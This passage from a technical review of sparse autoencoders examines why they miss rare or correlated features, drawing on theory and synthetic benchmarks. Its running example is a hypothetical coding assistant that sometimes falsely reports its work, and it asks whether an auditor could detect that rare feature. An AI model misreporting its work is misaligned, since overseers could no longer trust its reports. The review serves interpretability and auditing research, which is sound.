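If two features point in opposite directions and fire together with strengths 1.0 and 0.8, the activation contains only the difference, 0.2. The SAE assigns 0.2 to the first feature and 0 to the second, so it reconstructs the activation perfectly but underestimates the first feature and misses the second. With three directions 120 degrees apart and strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the solution is 0.3, 0 and 0.

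A feature that fires alone avoids these effects because no other feature is active to cancel it. Cui and colleagues prove that as sparsity $S$ approaches 1, their solution recovers every feature's strength exactly. In a synthetic test with 200 latents on 20-dimensional activations, they also found that each latent responded to fewer features as $S$ rose.

Suppose one feature in an opposed pair fires on 20% of inputs and the other fires independently on 0.01%. The common feature interferes with 20% of the rare feature's firings, while the rare feature interferes with only 0.01% of the common feature's. The sparsity of the features that overlap with a rare feature, rather than its own, therefore protects it from shrinking.

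Cui and colleagues also state that the solution is unique under extreme sparsity, but this appears to need a further condition. For example, if four features in two dimensions point up, down, left and right, four latents along the diagonals can reconstruct every activation perfectly, even though none has a cosine above 0.71 with any feature. The feature pointing right activates the two right-hand diagonal latents at 0.71 each. Tang and colleagues show a similar case, in which rotated latents reconstruct four features with almost no loss. A sparsity penalty would rule out the diagonal dictionary, because it uses two latents where one would do. The closed form has a similar problem with the three directions above, because it leaves an error that a fourth latent could remove. Sparse data alone is therefore not enough, and the SAE's codes have to be sparse too.

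The theorem also assumes far more sparsity than is realistic. Suppose there are 16,384 independent features, and 99% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one. Each feature could then fire on only about one input in 820,000, and 98% of inputs would have no active features. Cui and colleagues allowed 32 active latents per input in their experiments on the language model Pythia-160M.

### When the objective prefers the wrong direction

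Even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, an SAE might learn the wrong directions because they give a lower loss. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (ICML 2026) argues that this explains several known failures. It analyses how much of the unexplained part of the activation projects onto a candidate direction above the sparsity threshold. The events in the title are, roughly, the sets of inputs for which the projection exceeds that threshold.

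A small calculation illustrates why merging can pay. Consider two perpendicular features of strength 1, and an L1 SAE that has yet to learn its first latent. If $r$ is the unexplained part of the activation, a latent with direction $w$ and an ideal encoder lowers the loss by $\max(w \cdot r - \lambda/2,\, 0)^2$. Let $\lambda/2 = 0.2$. Suppose that each feature fires alone on a fraction $q$ of inputs and that both fire together on a fraction $c$. A latent for one feature and a latent halfway between the two then lower the average loss by

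$$\text{one feature: } 0.64\,q + 0.64\,c \qquad\quad \text{halfway: } 0.51\,q + 1.47\,c$$

The halfway direction has the lower loss if $c$ is more than about 15% of $q$. For independent features, this happens when each fires on more than about 13% of inputs, so sparser ones don't merge in this way. Without a penalty, the halfway direction would have the lower loss if the features ever fired together.

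Correlated features can merge no matter how sparse they are. If each feature fires alone on one input in a million, and both fire together on another one in a million, then $c$ equals $q$ and training strongly favors the halfway direction. Overall sparsity helps only because it usually makes features less likely to fire together.

According to the event-regime analysis, merging and splitting (the division of one feature among several latents) come from the objective itself. Absorption arises as directions are learned one after another, because the first ones change what is left to explain and the later ones fit the remainder. Different random starts can therefore lead to different dictionaries. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) likewise shows in a lemma that L1 and TopK constraints favour splitting and absorption over the true decomposition when both reconstruct equally well.

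In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that every local optimum of L1 dictionary learning must meet, without assuming how the data were generated. Sparse, independent features meet these conditions whatever the angle between their directions. But an optimal latent never turns on only while another is active, as a perfect false-report latent would. A dictionary with perfect latents for both features is therefore not an optimum of this objective, and more data of the same kind would not make it one.

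The event-regime analysis also identifies conditions under which direction recovery and detection go together, such as when a single feature dominates a latent's events. The encoder is another obstacle, because one weighted sum and a ReLU may be unable to express the ideal rule for when a latent fires. An iterative search for the sparsest code could do better, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports an argument that a network may be unable to use features that only such a search can read. If so, the encoder's limits matter less for the features that affect the model's behaviour.

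Training may not reach the optimum that the theory describes. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports on 200 SAEs trained on data with 256 known features. In theory, nested features should have merged, but no latent met the criterion for merging, even where every feature belonged to a nested pair. Recovery was still poor, with only 0.42% of the possible matches reaching a cosine of 0.95. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, with about ten times as many active latents as true features.

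### Which assumptions fail for language models

| Result | What it assumes | What language models are like |
|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer | Every set of $k$ features occurs, and reconstruction is exact | Many sets never occur, and SAEs leave some error |
| Gribonval and Schnass | Independent features with equal rates, no more of them than dimensions | Related concepts occur together, rates differ widely, and features are probably in superposition |
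| Peng and colleagues | The same number of features on every input, and any feature sometimes fires without any given other | The number varies, and some features fire only alongside another |
| Cui and colleagues | Independent, equally common features that almost always fire alone, with no positive overlaps | Many features are active at once, and some directions probably overlap positively |

Peng and colleagues have a second theorem for features that depend on a parent, but it requires exactly one of the parent's two child features to be active at a time. The coding assistant would then need a feature for true reports as well as one for false reports, but a model might represent only false reports because they are the exception.

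All four results also assume that the whole activation is a sparse sum. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues found evidence against this in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained a small linear component with 24 dimensions alongside the SAE to capture whatever was not sparse. This removed up to 84% of the latents that fire very often. Deleting the component made the model's next-token loss 7.5 times as large. A standard SAE has to use latents to represent this dense part, which leaves fewer for rare features.

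The sample counts assume independent draws, but neighbouring tokens share much of their content. Lubana et al. (2026), in *Priors in Time*, built an SAE that separates what the context predicts from what is new in each activation. It identified event boundaries and parsed ambiguous sentences that existing SAEs handled badly. Because tokens in a document share context, a rare feature that fires a thousand times in five long documents may always appear with the same few other features, which leaves the SAE little evidence for separating it from them.

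## How many rare features are recovered when the true features are known?

Researchers can count the features an SAE recovers if they create the features themselves. They choose a set of directions, add a few of them together to make each artificial activation, train an SAE on these activations and compare its latents with the chosen directions. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tested SAEs this way in a 2022 interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Korznikov and colleagues take their measure of direction recovery from that report. Earlier tests of this kind typically had about two latents per dimension, but an SAE for a language model often has 32 or more.

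Two larger tests from 2026 disagree less than they seem to. Korznikov and colleagues report that most SAE designs recover less than a tenth of the features, but rarity explains only part of this low recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report a best detection F1 of about 0.88, but this score excludes at least three quarters of the features.

### Independent features and a matched SAE

Korznikov and colleagues' data has 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, which fire independently with strengths around 1. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, both matching the true values for the data. A latent would hardly ever pass the recovery threshold, a cosine of 0.8, by chance, since the nearest of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.34.

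In one version of the data, all features fire at the same rate. In the other, the rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in 16 to one in 316,000, so each tenfold range contains about 740 features.

| SAE design | Recovered with equal rates | Recovered with unequal rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 297 of 3,200 (9%) |
| JumpReLU | 3 of 3,200 | 225 of 3,200 (7%) |
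| Matryoshka (with the BatchTopK rule) | 1 of 3,200 | 7–9% |

Three of the four designs recovered almost no features even when all features occurred at the same rate. The TopK SAE recovered nearly every feature from the same data, so the data contains enough information to recover them. TopK differs from BatchTopK mainly in that it limits active latents for each input rather than across a whole batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's simpler rule may be more stable in this setting, but they don't test that explanation.

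BatchTopK's 9% recovery therefore reflects both rarity and some other weakness. TopK gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of unequal rates. With the same overlap, width and L0, its recovery fell from 99.9% with equal rates to 43% with unequal rates. BatchTopK and JumpReLU did better with unequal rates. A likely reason is that the most common features then fire ten times as often as any feature in the equal-rate version, so they make up a larger share of the loss.

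Almost all the features that the SAEs recovered were common. The Matryoshka SAE found slightly more features of medium frequency than BatchTopK and JumpReLU, but it missed some of the most common. The features' rates are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, so the counts can be converted into rough frequency cut-offs. If an SAE recovered features strictly from most to least common, the rarest of BatchTopK's 297 features would have a rate of about one in 40, and the rarest of TopK's 43% would have a rate of about one in 1,100. The false-report feature in the coding example, at one in 10,000 tokens, would fall well below both cut-offs.

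Missing the rare features hardly lowers explained variance, since the rarer half of these features accounts for less than 1% of the variance. The 297 most common features account for about 60%. The BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs both explained 71%, so some of that must have come from latents that matched no feature.

With equal rates, these two designs explained 67% of the variance with only three features right. But 20 latents chosen from 3,200 can describe a point in 100 dimensions well whatever their directions are. In a dictionary of random directions, the one closest to the activation has a cosine of 0.34 with it, so subtracting the activation's component along that direction removes about 12% of the squared length. Doing this 20 times, each time on the remainder, leaves about 8%. An SAE's encoder chooses its latents in one pass and would do worse than this search, but 67% is still no evidence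 that it found the true features.

Korznikov and colleagues do not report how many synthetic samples they trained on, so it is hard to say why TopK missed the other 57%. The SAE had a latent available for every feature, so it was not too narrow. By the earlier averaging argument, about 36 labelled examples would be enough to find a direction to within a cosine of 0.8 when 20 other features are active. The rarest feature fires 36 times in about 11 million samples. If training used fewer samples than that, the data contained too few examples of the rarest features. If it used many more, slow learning or dead latents are more likely causes.

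### Dependent features in *SynthSAEBench*

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 features active per input. A feature fires when a Gaussian random number drawn for it exceeds a threshold set by the feature's firing rate. Correlations between these random numbers make features fire together more often than they would by chance.

The generator then arranges 10,880 of the features in a hierarchy of 128 trees, with four children under each parent and three levels below each root. A child can fire only when its parent does, and at most one child of each parent can fire at a time. These rules suppress many firings, so the generator raises the children's initial probabilities to keep their final rates close to the intended ones. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's. The false-report feature would be a child of the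 reporting feature in such a tree.

The benchmark's recommended SAEs have 4,096 latents and are trained on 200 million samples. The benchmark tests five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and the best F1, which peaked at about 0.88, but they reconstructed poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK scored similarly on all measures. Raising L0 increased recall and reduced precision. Better detection is possible, since supervised linear classifiers averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features.

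We can learn little about rare features from the F1 of 0.88 because the benchmark averages over latents rather than features. It matches each latent to the feature that best fits its decoder direction and calculates F1 for that pair. With 4,096 latents, the average includes at most 4,096 features. The other 12,288 or more affect neither F1 nor MCC. If every feature without a matching latent counted as zero, the F1 would be at most 0.22.

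The features left out are probably the rarer ones, since those have the smallest $p\,m^2$. The benchmark also lowers the average strength from 5.0 for the most common feature to 4.0 for the rarest, which reduces the rarest feature's $p\,m^2$ by a further 36%.

The benchmark also has a practical version of the random-dictionary calculation. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks one latent at a time, subtracts its contribution and picks the next to fit what remains. It had the highest explained variance of the five designs but poor F1 and MCC. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the 16,384 features. With fewer dimensions, the features were more crowded, and the Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well, while explained variance fell for the other designs. The step-by-step search improved the reconstruction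 by using accidental overlaps between directions.

### What the ablations vary

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the strength of the random correlations. Stronger correlations slightly lowered F1 and had mixed effects on MCC. They raised explained variance for every design except Matryoshka, where dead latents seem to have interfered. These results fit the idea that SAEs mix correlated features into one latent. Changing the number of underlying correlation patterns from 1 to 100 had almost no effect.

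These runs cover only weak correlations, so they don't show that correlation is harmless. At the benchmark's standard setting, the paper's procedure gives the random numbers for two features a typical correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative. The runs go up to two and a half times that setting, but a numerical safeguard shrinks all the correlations when any feature depends too heavily on the shared patterns. With 16,384 features, the safeguard should take effect soon after the setting passes its standard value, keeping the typical correlation at about 0.08 however high the setting goes. The hierarchy is a much stronger form of dependence, and making it deeper, with six levels and two children per parent, did not change the ranking of the designs.

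The firing-rate runs multiplied every rate by the same factor and adjusted the SAE's L0 to match, for example from 25 to 12.5 when all the rates were halved. This changes overall sparsity, but each feature keeps its share of the loss. The ranking again stayed broadly the same. None of the ablations changes how much rarer the rare features are than the common ones, so the benchmark's results don't isolate the effect of relative rarity.

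When each feature's strength varied more from one firing to the next, MCC rose and F1 fell for every design. Strong firings make a direction easier to learn, but weak ones are hard to distinguish from interference.

### A latent for every feature

Vafaii and colleagues used the benchmark with 16,384 latents, one for each true feature, and switched off the link between a child feature's strength and its parent's. They measured recovery of rare features with Rare F1, the average detection F1 over the least frequent quarter of the true features. A rare feature that no latent detects therefore lowers the score.

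Vafaii and colleagues evaluated on a million held-out samples, so the standard error of a 50% recall estimate is about two percentage points even for the rarest features. BeFOND, the training method they propose, had a higher Rare F1 than the BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU baselines.

About half of the latents in the standard JumpReLU SAEs are dead, which limits what that baseline can recover. If the surviving latents represented the most common features, none of the rarest quarter of features would have a latent. Even the rarest feature fires about 100,000 times during training, so a lack of examples can't explain this.

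If the *SynthSAEBench* generator stretches its frequency curve linearly between the highest and lowest rates, the features that count towards Rare F1 fire between once in 1,000 and once in 2,000 inputs. The false-report feature in the coding example is at least five times rarer than any of these when the assistant is working. In web text, at the invented rate of one in 100 million tokens, it is 50,000 times rarer than the rarest feature in the benchmark. Many other behaviours that an auditor cares about would probably also fall below the benchmark's range, so an SAE could score perfectly on Rare F1 and still miss all of them.

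### Why the studies differ

| | Korznikov and colleagues | *SynthSAEBench*, recommended width | *SynthSAEBench*, full width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 3,200 in 100 | 16,384 in 768 | 16,384 in 768 |
| Latents | 3,200 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Average overlap with the closest other feature | about 0.36 | about 0.15 | about 0.15 |
| Firing rates | one in 160, or from one in 16 to one in 316,000 | from 40% to one in 2,000 | from 40% to one in 2,000 |
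| Dependence between features | none | hierarchy and weak correlations | hierarchy and weak correlations |
| Training samples | not reported | 200 million | 200 million |
| Main scores | share of features with a cosine above 0.8 | F1 averaged over latents, and MCC | F1 averaged over features, and MCC |

The overlap in the table is the absolute cosine between a feature and its closest neighbour, averaged over all features. The smaller test's value of 0.36 follows from the geometry of random directions. *SynthSAEBench* reports 0.15, which matches the same calculation for its setup. Typical interference differs by a similar factor. It is about 0.21 in *SynthSAEBench*, which has 34 active features in 768 dimensions, and 0.45 in the smaller test.

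The range of rates matters at least as much. About half of the features in the unequal version of the smaller test are rarer than any in *SynthSAEBench*. An SAE that recovered every feature with a rate above one in 2,000, and none below, would recover all the features in *SynthSAEBench* and about 49% of those in the unequal version of the smaller test.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on *SynthSAEBench* and measured the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) between true and learned features.

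| Design | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | MMCS, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | MMCS, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK came first again, so its success is not limited to independent features in 100 dimensions. Matryoshka came last, although it had the best MCC of the five designs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran on the same benchmark. Those five did not include plain TopK.

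The training method may explain part of that reversal. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their Matryoshka SAEs a modified auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents in each nested dictionary on that dictionary's own error. This change reduced the number of dead latents and improved the results, especially at low L0.

Korznikov and colleagues don't state the SAE width for these runs, so it may differ too. A latent can't be close to many nearly perpendicular features at once, because the squares of its cosines with them add up to about 1 at most. An average of 0.825 over all 16,384 features would therefore require at least about 11,000 latents. Either the SAEs were much wider than the recommended 4,096, or the average was taken over latents instead of features. Until that is clear, these scores can be compared across the four designs but not with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results.

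In the same table, the designs that reconstruct best also recover features best. The two rankings are identical at an L0 of 20, and at 100 only JumpReLU and BatchTopK swap places, by tiny margins. Poor reconstruction was therefore a warning sign of poor recovery in these runs, and it may have been one in the smaller test too. The data in that test contains no noise, so a dictionary of the true features could reconstruct it almost perfectly. The SAEs there explained only 0.67 or 0.71 of the variance, so their training had probably gone badly. Korznikov and colleagues call 0.67 reasonably good compared with the roughly 0.8 that SAEs reach on real activations. But nobody knows the best achievable score on real activations, so an auditor couldn't use the same reasoning to spot bad training there.

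### Are synthetic tests fair?

These activations are synthetic, so the results may not carry over to language models. Features in a real model may not be linear, and their directions are unlikely to be random. Real activations may also contain structure that helps an SAE, so one that fails on synthetic data might do better on them.

Both groups reply that failure under ideal assumptions is informative. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. SAEs assume that features are linear directions, and the benchmark's features are built that way, so a design that fails there is very unlikely to work on a real model. They add that people often explain SAE failures on language models by saying that this assumption doesn't quite hold, but SAEs struggle on the benchmark even though it does hold there. Korznikov and colleagues make a similar argument about independence. Real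 features are correlated, and they think this would only make the task harder.

These replies work only if the synthetic data is easier than real activations in every way that matters. Korznikov and colleagues' data is easier because its features are linear and independent, but probably harder because they overlap more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion random features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would produce an overlap of roughly 0.15. No plausible number of random directions would reach 0.36 in that many dimensions. The comparison isn't decisive, because related concepts in a real model may overlap more than random directions do, but it is a good reason not to treat 7–9% as an upper limit on what SAEs recover from language models.

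Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's near-perfect recovery is an artefact of the simplified setting, partly because TopK SAEs with frozen random parts scored about as well as trained ones on real activations. If the setting is easier than reality, they can reasonably discount a success there while taking a failure seriously. But if it is harder in some respects, the failures may be artefacts too.

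*SynthSAEBench* seems more realistic, because it reproduces several patterns that researchers had already seen in SAEs for language models. Matryoshka SAEs probe well and reconstruct poorly, Matching Pursuit SAEs do the opposite, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs perform about equally, and supervised classifiers beat them all. These matches support using the benchmark to compare SAE designs. They are much weaker evidence that SAEs for language models miss the same fraction of features, because that fraction depends on settings nobody can check. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how many features a language model has, how strongly those features are correlated or how much they overlap.

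A test at the recommended width may also be unfair, since 4,096 latents can't represent 16,384 features one by one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and say the goal is to recover clean features even with too few latents. That's a reasonable design goal, but testing whether an SAE would learn the rare tail if it had room requires the full-width setting.

Synthetic tests show that an SAE with enough latents and the correct L0 can still fail to find features that are sparse and linear. When all features occurred at equal rates, three designs met those conditions but recovered at most three of the 3,200 features. The tests also show that a design that can find nearly all the features may miss more than half of them when some become much rarer than others.

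Testing the firing rates that matter to an auditor mainly takes computing time. *SynthSAEBench* lets users change the firing rates, and training on 200 million samples takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 graphics processor. A feature that fires once in ten million inputs would fire about 1,000 times in ten billion samples, and a run of that length would take 12 to 17 hours at the same speed.

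## What does correlation do when the dictionary is too small or too sparse?

An SAE can miss rare features even when every feature fires independently. When features are correlated, the SAE can also blend them, because a latent can lower the reconstruction error by pointing between two features that often fire together. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that this happens when the SAE has fewer latents than there are features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found similar blending in SAEs that have enough latents but let too few fire at once.

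### One latent for two features

Take two perpendicular features of strength 1. The common feature has direction $f_c$. The rare feature has direction $f_r$ and fires only alongside the common one, on a fraction $q$ of its firings. The SAE has a single latent, which fires with activation 1 exactly when the common feature does. On those inputs, its decoder direction $w$ leaves an average squared error of

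$$(1-q)\,\|f_c - w\|^2 + q\,\|f_c + f_r - w\|^2$$

The vector with the smallest average squared distance to a set of points is their mean, so the best choice is

$$w = f_c + q\,f_r, \qquad \cos(w, f_r) = \frac{q}{\sqrt{1+q^2}}$$

If $q = 0.2$, the latent has a cosine of about 0.20 with the rare feature and 0.98 with the common one. If $q = 0.001$, the cosine with the rare feature is about 0.001.

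In the coding example, $q$ is 0.01, so the reporting latent has a cosine of 0.01 with the false-report direction. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so even an auditor who knew the false-report direction couldn't distinguish this overlap from chance. The latent's activations don't help either. The latent fires on every false report, but 99% of its firings are on true ones, so its F1 as a false-report detector is about 0.02. If the encoder points the same way as the decoder, the activation is 1% higher on false reports, but ordinary variation in strength would hide that difference.

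Including such a small trace reduces the SAE's error only slightly. A latent that points exactly along $f_c$ leaves an average error of $q$ each time it fires, while the blended latent leaves $q(1-q)$. Blending therefore removes a fraction $q$ of the error, or 0.1% when $q = 0.001$.

Companions that often fire with a common feature tilt its latent much more than rare companions do. Suppose that 100 perpendicular features, none with its own latent, each appear on 10% of the common feature's firings and nowhere else. The latent's cosine with the common feature then falls to $1/\sqrt{1 + 100 \times 0.1^2} \approx 0.71$, below the 0.8 threshold of Korznikov and colleagues. With 1,000 such companions, each appearing on only 0.1% of the common feature's firings, the cosine would stay above 0.999.

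### Hedging in toy data

Chanin and colleagues trained one-latent SAEs on two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The first feature fired on 25% of inputs, and they varied how the second depended on it.

To predict the results, the calculation needs a decoder bias and a second rate, $r$, which is the chance that the second feature fires when the first does not. When the latent is off, the bias is the whole reconstruction, so its best value is $r f_2$. When the latent is on, the bias and the decoder direction together should equal $f_1 + q f_2$. That gives

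$$w = f_1 + (q - r)\,f_2$$

| Relation between the features | $q$ | $r$ | Predicted component of $f_2$ | What the trained latent contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Only $f_1$, while the bias contained $f_2$ at strength 0.2 |
| Hierarchical ($f_2$ fires only with $f_1$) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | A component of $f_2$ about a quarter the size of its $f_1$ component |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | A positive component of $f_2$ under a weak L1 penalty |
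| Anti-correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | A negative component of $f_2$ |

The hierarchical result is a quarter instead of 0.2 probably because the latent's activation was free to vary. When the encoder and decoder point the same way, the activation rises on inputs with both features, so the best direction tilts further from $f_1$. Without biases, the best angle $\theta$ from $f_1$ satisfies $\tan 2\theta = 2q/(1-q)$, which gives a ratio of 0.24 for $q = 0.2$. For a rare feature, the ratio is still almost exactly $q$.

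A stronger L1 penalty helped only with positive correlation, where the latent was a blend at a coefficient of 0.001 but matched $f_1$ at 0.1. Chanin and colleagues explain that a positive component of $f_2$ makes the latent fire on inputs where $f_2$ occurs alone, which the penalty discourages. The penalty made no difference in the hierarchical data, because $f_2$ never occurs alone there, or with negative correlation, because a negative component doesn't make the latent fire more often. This explanation applies to the encoder. The formula above doesn't predict that the latent will match $f_1$, because it still puts 0.1 of $f_2$ into the decoder of a latent that fires only with $f_1$.

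The false-report feature belongs to the hierarchical case, so a stronger penalty wouldn't remove its trace from the reporting latent.

When two features nearly always fire together, a single latent may match neither. Chanin and colleagues calculated the loss for a case where $f_1$ fires alone on 10% of inputs and with $f_2$ on 30%, so $q = 0.75$. The loss is lowest when the latent points between the two feature directions, with or without an L1 penalty. According to the angle formula, the best latent has a cosine of 0.76 with $f_1$ and 0.65 with $f_2$, so neither feature would count as recovered at a threshold of 0.8.

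With a second latent and the weak L1 penalty, the SAEs learned both features perfectly, whether the features were correlated or anti-correlated. So correlation by itself doesn't prevent recovery. But the second feature fired on at least 12.5% of inputs, so these runs don't show that training would also find a rare correlated feature.

### Hedging in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in a language model, where the true directions are unknown, by adding latents to trained SAEs and watching how the old ones changed. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents and continued training for another 250 million. For comparison, they trained a copy on the same tokens without the extra latents. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent should lose that part.

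The hedging degree compares an SAE before and after 64 latents are added. It measures how much of the change in the old latents' decoder directions lies in the space spanned by the 64 new directions, then subtracts the same quantity for 64 random directions. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the score was much higher for SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents than for wider ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest width tested. BatchTopK SAEs scored higher than L1 SAEs, perhaps because the L1 penalty discourages some positive blending. Matryoshka SAEs should be especially prone to hedging in their small inner dictionaries.

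In a separate run, they added one latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent fired on links to CSS style sheets in web pages. Among the old latents, the one that lost the largest component of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used in those links. Other kinds of links also use "rel", so the old latent looks like a general one that had contained part of a more specific feature.

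The random baseline weakens the evidence from the widest SAEs. Training noise probably moves old latents mainly along directions where activations vary a lot, and the new latents probably point along such directions too. A small positive score could therefore appear without hedging. The style-sheet example is more convincing because the meanings fit, but it is only one case.

Neither test provides much evidence about rare features. New latents tend to learn the features with the largest remaining $p\,m^2$, so the score mostly reflects relatively common features that the original SAE had no room for.

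### Too few active latents

An SAE with a latent for every feature can still blend features if its L0 is too low. If thirty features are present on an input but only twenty latents may fire, the SAE must leave ten features out. An active latent can then reduce the error by including part of a feature that was left out.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove this for perpendicular features and a TopK SAE with no biases, whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder. Start from a perfect dictionary and tilt latent $i$ towards feature $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The expected loss changes at the rate

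$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon = 0} = -2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

Here $A$ is the event that latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is present, but latent $j$ is not among the $k$ largest. The strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$ are positive, so tilting lowers the loss if $A$ ever happens. The perfect dictionary is then not even a local minimum, and training will move away from it.

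In one example, the first feature fires alone on 40% of inputs, both features fire together on another 40%, and only one latent may fire per input. The perfect dictionary has a loss of 0.4, but the loss falls to 0.154 if the first latent mixes the two features in a ratio of three to two.

The toy experiments on L0 used BatchTopK SAEs, whose L0 can be fractional. One dataset had five perpendicular features, each firing on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four each gained a component of the first feature, even though training started from the correct dictionary. A correlation of −0.4 produced negative components, and a correlation of zero produced no mixing.

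The theorem alone doesn't explain those last two results. It requires only that features sometimes occur together, not that they are correlated, and its formula always favours a positive tilt. The results probably differ because the trained SAEs had a decoder bias. As in the one-latent case, the bias can supply the average of what the SAE leaves out, and the latents then correct for departures from that average, which are positive for correlated features, negative for anti-correlated ones and close to zero for independent ones. A BatchTopK SAE in effect applies one threshold to all latents, so whether it leaves out one feature depends little on which others are present. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of latents on each input, so one latent can displace another, which could cause some mixing even between independent features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK and expected it to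 behave like BatchTopK, but the two designs gave very different results in Korznikov and colleagues' test.

A larger dataset had 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. When the SAE's L0 was also 11, it learned all 50 features. When the SAE's L0 was 5, every latent was wrong to some degree, but the SAE's mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary at the same L0. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and at low L0 that comparison would favour the blended dictionary over the correct one.

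The theorem also suggests that if feature $j$ is rare and the strengths are equal, the best tilt of a common latent $i$ is roughly the share of its firings on which feature $j$ is present but left out. That share is at most $q$, so the common latent again contains almost none of the rare feature.

The effect in the other direction can be large. If an SAE has a latent for false reports, and the reporting latent doesn't fire on half of the inputs where the false-report latent does, then with equal strengths and no bias, the best direction for the false-report latent has a cosine of 0.92 with its own feature and 0.38 with the reporting feature. If the reporting latent never fires on these inputs, both cosines are 0.71. In the 50-feature data, the latents for common features were the worst affected, but the most common feature in that data fires only seven times as often as the rarest. The test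 doesn't cover pairs like the one in the coding example, where the rates differ by a factor of 100.

### Finding the right L0

Setting L0 too high causes a different kind of mixing, because the spare latents let the SAE reconstruct equally well with many wrong directions. At an L0 of 18 in the 50-feature data, some latents blended features, but many were still correct.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed L0 during training. The SAE learned the correct features when L0 started at 20 and fell to 11, but when L0 started at 2 and rose to 11, many latents were still wrong at the end. Setting L0 too low is therefore riskier than setting it too high, because correcting it later may not repair the dictionary.

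To detect a wrong L0 without knowing the features, they average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{L(L-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(w_i, w_j)|$$

where $L$ is the width. If two otherwise perpendicular latents of length one each contain a component $\gamma$ of the same third feature, the cosine between them is $\gamma^2$. Widespread mixing therefore raises the average. In the toy data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0, and this roughly held when 50 features had to share 40 dimensions.

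They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. As L0 increased, $c_{\text{dec}}$ fell steeply until L0 reached about 200, then flattened or rose. Performance on more than 100 tasks, which involved predicting labelled concepts from a few latents, peaked near the same L0. The measure is more useful for ruling out very low L0 values than for identifying the best one, because some curves are almost flat over a wide range.

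Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is around 200–250. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0, because most of the open SAEs listed on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE latents, have an L0 below 100. That's plausible for similar SAEs on the same model, but the list covers several models, and the right L0 also depends on the SAE's width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 toy features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, and some hedging remained even at that L0.

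A single average L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, the decoder directions showed signs that some latents were firing too often and others too rarely. When L0 was high, JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did better than BatchTopK SAEs on the labelled concepts.

An SAE can also have a good $c_{\text{dec}}$ when its latents for rare features are badly blended, because $c_{\text{dec}}$ averages over all pairs of latents. An SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs. If 100 rare latents all contained enough of one common feature to have cosines of 0.5 with each other, they would raise $c_{\text{dec}}$ by about 0.000005. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions give a $c_{\text{dec}}$ of about 0.017.

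### When stronger features hide weaker ones

A feature can also disappear because the features that accompany it are stronger. Suppose that every input contains one of 100 features with strength 1 and one of another 100 with strength 0.9, chosen independently, and that all 200 features are equally common. If an SAE has 100 latents and only one can fire at a time, its average squared error is about 0.81 if it learns the stronger set, 1 if it learns the weaker set, and 1.11 if it splits its latents evenly between them. Learning only the stronger features is the best of these three options, although the strengths differ by only 10%.

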